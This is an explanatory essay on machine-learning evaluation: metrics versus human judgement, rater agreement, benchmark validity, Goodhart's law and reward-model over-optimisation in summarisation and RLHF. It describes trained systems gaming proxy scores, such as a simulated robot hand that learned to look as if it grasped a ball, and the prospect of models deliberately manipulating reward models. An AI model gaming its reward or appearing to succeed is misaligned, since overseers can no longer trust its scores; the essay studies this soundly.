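# Objective and Subjective Evaluation in Machine Learning: What Metrics Measure and What People Care About

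## Automatic metrics, human judgement and the property they stand for

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from data rather than following rules written by a programmer. Developers can't tell how good such a program is by reading its code, so they have to run it and judge the output, which might be a translation, a medical prediction or a piece of software. Researchers call this evaluation and do it in two main ways. Either a program applies a fixed formula to the outputs and returns a number, or people look at the outputs and say how good they are. The formula is cheaper to use and easier to repeat, but it usually measures a stand-in for what people want, so a system can score well without doing what they want.

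In an invented example, a translation system receives the French sentence "Le médecin n'a pas prescrit d'antibiotiques". A translator has already supplied a reference version, "The doctor did not prescribe antibiotics". The system produces "The doctor did prescribe antibiotics". One very simple automatic metric is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference. All five do, so the output scores 100%. A bilingual nurse, rating the same output from 1 to 5, gives it a 1 because it reverses the meaning. A second system produces "The physician prescribed no antibiotics". Only two of its five words occur in the reference, so it scores 40%, but the nurse gives it a 5.

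The word-overlap score is an automatic metric, meaning that a fixed program or formula computes it and no person makes a judgement during scoring. It is also an objective evaluation, because anyone who applies the scoring rule to the same output gets the same result. The nurse's rating is a subjective evaluation, because it depends on a person's judgement of the output. The hospital wants a faithful translation, so faithfulness is the target property, and anything people measure in its place is a proxy. The nurse's rating is a closer proxy here than the word-overlap score, but it is still a proxy because she may be tired or may dislike a phrase for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

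"Objective" therefore describes only the scoring rule. The overlap rule is objective, yet it ranks the two translations in the wrong order. An evaluation with an objective rule still depends on human judgement, but at an earlier stage, when somebody wrote the reference translation and somebody else decided that shared words would count. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, distinguish the annotator, who labels the test data before the system runs, from the evaluator, who assesses the system's output. An automatic metric replaces the evaluator but still relies on the annotator. Carro, Mester and colleagues also warn against confusing a criterion, such as correctness, with the metric that quantifies it, because anyone who does so can no longer ask whether the metric suits the purpose.

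A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeated measurements, or different raters, agree, and valid to the extent that it tracks the target property. A fixed program is perfectly reliable when it scores a fixed output. It is less reliable when it scores a system that gives different outputs to the same input, because a second run can yield a different score. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that many current systems vary in this way.

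### The argument for metrics

Researchers who favour automatic metrics point to their practical benefits for research. Writing a metric means reducing a vague aim such as "understand images" to something a program can check, which often makes the problem manageable. Researchers can then agree on whether a new method did better on the test, even if the score tracks the target property imperfectly. Teams with very different methods can run the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and compare their scores directly. A good metric also detects small gains, which can add up over years.

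On this view, human evaluation is a poor substitute. It costs much more than automatic scoring, and university researchers often need approval from an ethics board before collecting ratings. It is slow, so researchers get fewer rounds of trial and correction. The ratings are also noisier than most automatic scores.

Suppose raters approve of 70% of an old system's outputs and 71% of a new system's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher using a separate sample for each system needs about 33,000 judgements per system. At a minute each, rating would take about 550 hours per system. Showing raters both systems' answers to the same inputs would reduce the number needed. Automatic scoring has the same sampling error, but a program can score another 33,000 short outputs at almost no cost.

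Producing the outputs to be scored can be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of HELM, a broad set of language-model tests from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of computation on specialised chips for the open ones. Researchers could run older language benchmarks on a laptop within hours. Most of the new expense comes from running the models, so a human evaluation on the same scale would involve that expense plus the raters' pay.

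The best evidence that benchmarks have worked comes from image recognition. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts most of the familiar complaints about benchmarks, including gaming and poor transfer to the real world, but explains the decade of progress they drove by the stability of model rankings. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely matches their order on ImageNet, a far larger collection. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet in size but making it as different as they could otherwise. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. The record therefore supports the claim that one model is better than another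 much more firmly than the claim that a model will be right nine times out of ten in a particular hospital.

Even the rankings are less reliable for language models. Developers train these models on text from the web, and an evaluator usually cannot tell how much of it resembled the test. A worse model may rank higher because it trained on more text like the test. Language-model benchmarks also tend to combine many tasks into one ranking, and according to the essay, adding a few weak models can change the order of the strongest ones. The claim that metrics make methods comparable holds best for a single task and for training data that the evaluator controls.

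### Replies to the argument

In *Learning does not require evaluation metrics*, Reiter argues that machine learning is possible without metrics. Evaluators can compare a system's output with a reference answer, usually using a metric. They can also measure whether the system is useful (for example, whether patients fare better when their doctors consult it), ask people what they think of it, or time how fast it runs. These options are the same whether a system learned from data or follows hand-written rules. The yearly machine translation competition, for instance, includes human evaluation of every system entered, whatever technology it uses.

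Reiter adds the caveat that many learning systems work better if developers tune their hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts, and that tuning generally needs an estimate of quality after each trial. He suggests that small pilot studies with people could supply this estimate when there are only a few settings to tune, and says that he has not seen anyone discuss this in the research literature. This is a large concession, because speed and price matter most in work like tuning. Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, also describe training itself as repeated evaluation, in which a computed score connects the data to the changes made in the model. Reiter is right that nobody needs a metric to judge a finished system, but he does not show that developers could build systems at the present pace if people replaced the metric.

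Reiter's larger complaint is about the habit of following a standard recipe, in which somebody releases a dataset, somebody supplies a metric, and everyone else tries out learning algorithms and reports the score. He thinks this is reasonable when the data and the metric are good. When they are not, he compares the work to chasing the top score in a computer game. He guessed that well over half of the papers at the main language-processing conferences followed the recipe, but admitted that he had not counted.

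In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) sampled 200 papers from leading conferences, 100 on language (2017 to 2021) and 100 on computer vision (2019 to 2021). A quarter of the vision papers were on medical images. Of the 195 papers that evaluated a model, 76 reported accuracy or its complement, the error rate, and 175 used test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Only 31 reported whether differences were statistically significant, and 26 gave error bars or some other measure of spread. None of the 73 papers from the main computer-vision conference reported significance.

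The researchers' main concern is what happens when someone who wants to use a model in practice borrows these methods. They call an evaluation learner-centric if it helps to compare learning algorithms, and application-centric if it helps to predict what a model will do in a particular setting. A developer who picks a model for a clinic by its test accuracy has, on their analysis, made six assumptions one on top of another:

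- only the consequences of using the model matter, and not how its makers obtained the data or what they owe to the people affected;
- the setting reduces to the model's inputs and the correct answers;
- once the model has made its prediction, the input no longer matters;
- benefits and harms fit on a single numerical scale, across different people;
- all errors are equally bad;
- the test data resemble what the model will meet in use.

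By the end of the chain, the developer has replaced a broad question about a model in its surroundings with P(ŷ = y), the probability that the prediction ŷ equals the correct answer y. The developer can only estimate that probability from a sample.

A set of 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a tumour, illustrates the fifth assumption. A model that never reports a tumour misses all 50 and is 95% accurate, the same accuracy as a model that finds every tumour but raises 50 false alarms. For the third assumption, the researchers give the example of a vision system that fails to recognise a pedestrian. If the evaluator ignores the input, missing someone on the pavement counts the same as missing someone crossing the road.

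The sample is small and predates the spread of chatbots, and the researchers sorted the papers themselves. They also accept that most of these papers aimed to study learning algorithms, for which accuracy on similar data is a sensible measure. The problem arises when other people treat that accuracy as showing whether a system is fit for use. This seems to have persisted, and Weidinger and colleagues cite a survey in which, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative systems considered how people interact with them.

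### Agreement between raters

Noise in human ratings is something one can measure. The percentage of outputs on which two raters agree is a poor guide to it, because two people who say "good" most of the time will often agree by accident. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced a correction in 1960, now known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if each rater kept the same proportion of "good" and "bad" labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

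Suppose two raters judge 100 outputs, agree on 80 of them, and each call 70 good. Only one set of counts fits:

| | Rater B: good | Rater B: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: good | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Rater A: bad | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

By chance, both raters would say "good" 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the time and "bad" 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the time, so pₑ is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. The raters agree 80% of the time, but that is only about halfway between chance and full agreement.

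Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is, so it is hard to interpret without the underlying counts. With the same 80 agreements, kappa would be 0.60 if each rater called half the outputs good, but about −0.11 if each called 90 of them good, because chance alone would then produce 82% agreement. One widely used scale labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but the statisticians who proposed it based the cut-offs on their own opinion. Critics also doubt the chance baseline, because raters who are unsure do not simply guess at random.

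A high kappa also doesn't show that the ratings are valid. If neither rater reads French, both might judge the English translations by their fluency and approve "The doctor did prescribe antibiotics". They could agree on all 100 outputs, rating some good and some bad, and reach a kappa of 1 without ever assessing whether a translation was faithful. Two computers running the word-overlap rule would also agree perfectly and still be wrong about the antibiotics sentence.

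Disagreement between raters is not always error. Hutchinson and colleagues object to the assumption that every question about language or images has one true answer, because interpretation often depends on culture. If half the raters find a joke offensive and half do not, a low kappa may accurately reflect a divided audience. Raters also make mistakes, and Saphra and colleagues caution that naive ways of collecting preferences have repeatedly favoured superficial features of a text.

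### Construct validity in language-model benchmarks

Checking reliability takes only a second rater or a second run. Checking validity is harder because it requires comparing a score with something nobody can measure directly. Psychologists faced this problem long ago in tests of personality and intelligence. They call a quantity like this a construct, and say a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure.

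*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the classical way to check whether benchmarks measure the ability they are meant to measure. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, which is called convergent validity. The pattern of correlations should also separate mathematics from other abilities, which is called discriminant validity. The simplest model that expresses both is a latent factor model. In its basic form, it treats each benchmark score as an unseen ability multiplied by a weight, plus an error specific to that benchmark. However, correlations alone can't show that the shared ability is mathematical reasoning. If five mathematics benchmarks all reward memorised solutions, their scores may correlate because they all measure memorisation.

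*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature to find out how often the people who build benchmarks look into any of this. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out articles that did not fit, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new or substantially altered benchmark.

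The reviewers divided every benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. GSM8K, for example, is a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is to answer word problems, and its metric is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to the stored one. The phenomenon is the target property, and the task and metric together are the proxy.

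Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical example. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Many relied on easily obtained datasets, 12.3% entirely and another 27.0% in part. To show the harm this can do, the review gives the example of an exam that forbids calculators. The numbers in such an exam are chosen for easy arithmetic, so a model's score on it does not predict how well the model will handle larger numbers.

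Exact match was by far the most common metric, used in 81.3% of the benchmarks and the only metric in 40.7%. Human ratings were used in 13.0%, and 1.8% used only human ratings. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, which is close to the share of papers reporting significance in the earlier sample by Hutchinson and colleagues, although the two teams counted slightly different things. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark was valid, but the standard for evidence was not high. It was met even when authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than others did.

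In their review, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics questions. They note that models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which probably means that test material got into the training data. They are more doubtful about the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general. A single score can thus be valid for one claim and not for another.

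The review is itself a subjective evaluation. To check its reliability, two reviewers independently read a random 46 of the papers, and their average kappa over 30 questions was 0.524. (This variant of kappa assumes that all answers are equally likely by chance, so the closeness to the worked example above is a coincidence.) That is enough agreement to trust the broad picture, but hardly enough to rely on the difference between 47.8% and, say, 44%. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which are influential in practice.

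### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure, even one already shown to be valid, tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. It comes from monetary policy. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes the trouble the British authorities had with a new approach they adopted in 1971. In a recollection reposted online as *goodharts law* (2018), he writes that some weakening of the old statistical relationships was to be expected in those turbulent years, but that the worst breakdowns seemed to come in exactly the quantities that officials had chosen as targets. He was joking when he remarked at a 1975 conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be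 a good measure", was written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, a version of which he had presented in Hungary in May 1974, proposed a parallel law about social statistics. The more heavily people rely on an indicator for decisions, the more prone it is to corruption and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. His example was the school achievement test, which is informative under ordinary teaching but loses its value, and damages the teaching, once scores become the goal. In machine learning, the corresponding force is optimisation pressure, which is how strongly people select or train systems or outputs to raise a score. Saphra and colleagues think the law applies most strongly when developers train a system on the same metric they later use to test it, as translation researchers were already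 doing in 2003.

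## Summaries and answers trained against a score

Goodhart's law gives the direction of an effect but not its size. Researchers can calculate the size by hand for best-of-n selection, the mildest kind of optimisation pressure. A system produces several outputs, a program scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Some translation systems re-rank their candidates in the same way.

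Suppose a metric gives an output the score M = V + E, where V is the output's true value and E is the metric's error. Suppose also that V and E are independent and that each follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variances add, so M has variance 2 and standard deviation √2. The highest of ten standard normal draws is 1.54 on average, so the highest-scoring of ten outputs has an expected score of 1.54 × √2, or about 2.2. Its expected true value is half that, about 1.1, because V and E are independent and have the same distribution, so each contributes equally to the winning score on average.

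| Outputs to choose from | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected value | Expected value with a perfect metric | Expected value if the metric also has a rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

The gap between score and value grows from 1.1 to 2.7 as the number of outputs to choose from increases, but value keeps rising too. A developer with this noisy metric gets about 71% of the value a perfect metric would deliver, however many outputs there are. Anyone who knows the two variances can remove the exaggeration by halving every score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a text on the theory of agents, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat for that reason. But halving every score leaves their order unchanged, so the developer still picks the same output.

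### When more selection makes things worse

The last column of the table shows how value can fall. It keeps the ordinary error but assumes that one output in 1,000 also triggers a fault in the metric, which adds a random 100 to 10,000 points unrelated to value. Among ten outputs, the fault occurs about 1% of the time and has little effect. Among 1,000, it occurs at least once in 63% of cases, and the developer then picks the output that received the most extra points, whatever its value. Among 10,000, it almost certainly occurs, so the developer's choice is effectively random.

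The fault crudely imitates a heavy tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. With normal error, a score of 10 most likely consists of 5 points of value and 5 of error, because two moderately unusual draws are more probable than one extreme draw. With heavy-tailed error, the extreme draw is more probable, so a very high score is mostly error.

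*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if an output's true value and the error in its score are independent, and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, the expected value of outputs above a score threshold returns to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, expected value keeps growing instead. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds a worse case. When the error follows a power law (a particularly heavy-tailed distribution) with a thicker tail than the goal, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

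Value can also fall without random error if the proxy holds only over the usual range. Suppose the quality of an answer L hundred words long is exactly 6L − L², which peaks at 300 words. Raters have seen only answers of 50 to 150 words, and over that range the straight line 4L + 1 predicts quality to within a quarter of a point. At 300 words the line predicts 13 but the true quality is 9, and at 600 words it predicts 25 but the true quality is 0. Checking the line against more answers of the usual length would not reveal the problem.

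### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures into four variants. In the regressional variant, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise, as in the first columns of the table. For example, if a researcher trains the same model 100 times from different random starting points and keeps the run with the best score on a small test, part of that run's lead is luck and will disappear on new questions. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact metric.

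In the extremal variant, selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The answer-length example is a case of this, in which the fitted line was too simple. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish such cases from a real change of regime, where even a rule that is correct for the observed range stops applying beyond it. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation, and adds that the extremal variant is harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

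The causal variant arises when someone acts on the proxy without affecting the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an example that also involves length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality in the data but does not cause it. Training a model to write longer answers therefore produces padding.

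In the adversarial variant, another party with different goals exploits the metric. A company whose customers choose by benchmark score might train its model on leaked test questions. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this variant with Campbell's law and with the (possibly apocryphal) story of colonial India, where officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. They note that the four variants often occur together, so a real failure may involve more than one.

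### Summarisers trained on word overlap

An early test of this in text summarisation used ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words and word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts two-word sequences, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained three versions of a program that summarised news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

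The supervised version learned to imitate human summaries by predicting each next word. Another version continued from there with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The program wrote two summaries of each article, one by drawing words at random from its own probabilities and one by always taking the most likely word. Training made the words of the random summary more probable if it had the higher ROUGE-L score of the two, and less probable if it had the lower. The mixed version combined this objective with imitation.

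Paulus and colleagues then showed readers the summaries of 100 articles without revealing which system wrote them. Five readers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the article's important parts.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
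| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L was by far the least readable. Its summaries often ended in short, broken-off sentences. One published example about a Formula 1 race ends in stray words and full stops, yet its ROUGE-1 is 50, against 41.58 for the supervised model's summary. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always reached the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

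A plausible explanation is that a fragment containing a likely word can increase overlap with the reference summary, and ROUGE doesn't penalize the bad grammar. Overlap is a more reasonable guide to quality when all the summaries are grammatical, as human summaries are, but training led the program to produce ungrammatical ones. Relevance fell too, even though ROUGE rewards shared content.

With 500 ratings per system, the 2.6-point fall in readability is unlikely to be due to chance. The mixed version's 0.28-point lead over the supervised one is less certain, since the published ratings have no error bars. Still, the mixed version shows that training partly on a flawed score need not ruin the output, provided something else keeps the language natural. Without the reader study, the pure reinforcement-learning model would have looked like a leading system. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with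 Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), a later paper on the same task, left a pure reinforcement-learning model (apparently this one) out of its table of scores because of the bad readability its developers had discussed.

### Summarisers trained on predicted preferences

ROUGE is easy to criticise because nobody thinks that shared words make a summary good. A reward model is a more direct proxy because it is trained on human preferences to predict which output people would prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this prediction serves as the training score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

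Hired labellers chose the better summary in each pair. From these choices, a reward model learned to give each summary y a score r(y), such that the probability that people prefer A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For example, a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being preferred. A summariser that had already learned by imitation was then trained by reinforcement learning to produce summaries with higher r.

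The training score also contained a penalty for drifting away from the imitating model, which the researchers measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance. If π(y) is the probability that the trained model writes output y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes it, then

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. For each output the logarithm records how many times likelier training has made it, and the formula averages this over what the trained model writes. KL is 0 if training changed nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and at 4 nats a typical output of the trained model is about e⁴, or 55, times likelier than it was at the start. The penalty is meant to keep outputs close to the kind on which the reward model was trained.

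To find out how far they could optimise against their reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an earlier version of it, with weaker and weaker penalties. Labellers then compared the results with the summaries that the posts' writers had supplied. With light optimisation, people liked the summaries better than before. As optimisation increased, they liked them less, but the predicted preference did not fall with theirs, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

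The summaries from the far end of the series, at a KL of about 250 nats, are strange. For a man of 28 who wants to learn gymnastics, the model wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Many of the others also have somebody "stubbornly" doing something, followed by a row of question marks and a misspelt plea for help. The rough gist of each post survives, so the reward model was still of some use. It had learned to tell ordinary summaries apart, but its training data contained no text like this.

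The same method worked very well in moderation. The final summarisers stopped at KL distances of 14 and 18 nats. People preferred the smaller summariser's output to the human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained by imitation. Training against an imperfect proxy was clearly better than not training against it, and the harm came from training for too long.

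Stiennon and colleagues also compared reward models with ROUGE by using each to select the best of up to 2,048 summaries. Human preference peaked with fewer candidates, and at a much lower level, when the selection was based on ROUGE. ROUGE also became less informative as the summarisers improved. It gave the higher score to the summary a labeller preferred about 57% of the time when both summaries came from a model trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance level, when both came from the model trained on human feedback. Some of that decline probably reflects smaller differences between the better summaries, because labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from about 70% to about 60%. The larger reward model still matched the labeller's preference on those summaries 62% of the time.

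The labellers' choices are themselves a proxy for summary quality, and they are biased towards longer summaries. The trained summarisers wrote longer summaries than the posts' writers did, and length accounts for about a third of the larger summariser's advantage over its counterpart trained by imitation. The reward model was more biased towards length than people were. When an editor improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

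### The gold-model experiment

Human comparisons are expensive, so the curve from Stiennon and colleagues has few points. Gao and colleagues drew curves with many more points by using a model instead of people. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred.

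The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold model's score throughout. The proxy approximated the gold model as an ordinary reward model approximates human judgement, but the researchers could obtain another thousand gold judgements at almost no expense.

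The researchers expressed the amount of optimisation as d = √KL. For best-of-n selection the KL distance has an exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats for the best of ten and 8.2 for the best of 10,000. After setting the starting model's average gold score to 0, they found that these two formulas fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

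The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β how strongly it bends back down. For best-of-n, the derivative α − 2βd is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative α − β log d − β is zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score peaks at βd.

With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. The best of ten answers would score 0.83 and the best of 10,000 would score 0.81, so generating a thousand times as many answers would give a slightly worse result. For reinforcement learning, with invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 after 20 nats and falls back to zero by about 148 nats.

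In the opening model with normal error, the winner's expected value stays between 0.92 and 0.95 times d from n = 10 to n = 10,000, so its graph against d is nearly a straight line. Normal error therefore lowers α but contributes almost nothing to β. Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy is a normally distributed gold score plus independent normal noise, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score. Each one-point increase in the proxy score raises the expected gold score by the gold variance divided by the total variance. Their measured gold scores fell, so such noise cannot be the only cause. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, in which the proxy scores answers unlike those it was trained on.

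The best-of-n formula also held on new data. The researchers chose it using results up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The formula describes averages over many questions, and scores on single questions are much more erratic. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that one small proxy scored highest out of ten was "A sponge". The highest-scoring of 100 answers was a passage about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge but a much lower gold score. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score slightly above the sponge's.

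Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so a language model could be optimised further against them before the gold score fell. More training labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no faster than one with 1.2 billion, contrary to what the researchers expected. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. The researchers tried only these two sizes, however.

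KL distance is not a good way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n selection for the same gain. A model can also change a lot in ways that affect neither score, or behave very differently with only a small KL distance if the change is well targeted.

### Limits of a synthetic gold standard

Gao and colleagues call their setup synthetic, and its main omission is the difference between labels and what people want. A labeller may prefer an answer that only appears to do the job. The researchers mention a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their experiment cannot detect that kind of failure because it defines one model's scores as the truth, so its curves describe only part of the loss a developer would face.

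The gold model is also a reward model, with the same architecture as the proxies. The two may make the same errors, so the gold model could also overrate answers that the proxy overrates, and the true peak would then come earlier than the measured one. The researchers acknowledge that correlation between reward models might prevent the results from applying to real settings. The setup may also be too harsh, or simply different, because the gold model's judgements are always consistent and those of real labellers are not. The human comparisons by Stiennon and colleagues are better evidence that the rise and fall are real, while the gold-model experiment is better evidence about the shape of the curve.

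All of this evidence comes from GPT-3-generation language models, which are now several generations old. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might stop holding once models could do so.

### Later evidence

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a curve of the same shape with a different training method. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, but they still over-optimise. The reinforcement-learning formula from Gao and colleagues described how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers at each KL distance, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL distance and win rate but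 did not cure the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Because the judge was again a model, this result does not fill the gap left by the synthetic gold standard.

Work from 2026 treats over-optimisation as a current problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists repetitive, overlong and stylistically exaggerated answers among its usual symptoms. It explains that a good fit to the preference data offers little protection, because developers estimate the reward from one set of answers and optimising against it then changes the answers it is applied to. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still bases its account of over-optimisation on Gao and colleagues and includes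 a schematic curve instead of new measurements. For current models, then, the evidence that over-optimisation happens is stronger than the evidence about where the peak lies.

### Stopping early and limiting drift

The obvious remedy is to stop before the peak. A developer does not have to find the peak exactly, because the curve is flat near the top. In the best-of-n illustration above, anything from the best of 30 to the best of 1,000 comes within 5% of the highest gold score. But the proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so someone has to measure the target property, or a better proxy for it, at several points during optimization.

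A KL penalty is meant to limit over-optimization automatically. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked no better than early stopping. Models trained with different penalties had the same gold score at the same KL distance, and a stronger penalty only made training converge sooner. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Kwa and colleagues show that when the error in a reward is heavy-tailed, a small KL distance from the original model doesn't guarantee that a higher reward makes the model more useful. If a few outputs have enormous rewards by mistake, a model can answer almost exactly as before and occasionally produce one of them. Producing an output with a mistaken reward of t about once in every t answers raises the average reward by about 1 point, whatever t is. The larger the error, the less often the model has to produce that output,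 and with a heavy-tailed reward the KL distance needed shrinks towards zero. The average reward can therefore rise without limit while the model is no more useful than before.

To see whether real reward models are like this, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, a small one and a medium-sized one with 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 pieces of text written by a chatbot, and also searched for inputs with extremely high rewards. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test on random strings was ambiguous. Inserting the best input from the search into 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point. These results are reassuring about those two models but are weaker evidence about others. The favourable theorems also assume that error is independent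 of value, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without assuming independence.

Researchers have applied the idea of limiting drift to best-of-n selection. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a method that scores each candidate on both its reward and its closeness to what the original model would typically write. This makes it harder for an odd answer to win on a high reward alone.

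### Ensembles, fresh labels and repaired rewards

Another approach is to improve the score. An ensemble trains several reward models and averages their predictions, so a bad answer scores highly only if most of them overrate it. In the opening model, averaging four metrics with independent errors would raise the expected value of the best of 100 outputs from 1.8 to 2.2. The gain is smaller if the metrics make the same mistakes. If they share half of their error variance, adding more metrics cannot raise that value above about 2.0. Reward models trained on the same labels are likely to share some errors, such as a preference for length. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two papers on ensembles. According to their titles, one found that ensembles help, and the other that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

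Fresh labels deal with the shift in the answers more directly. After some training, people judge the model's new answers, the developer trains a new reward model on the judgements, and optimisation continues against that. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement-learning formula to k such rounds, each covering an equal share of the distance d:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

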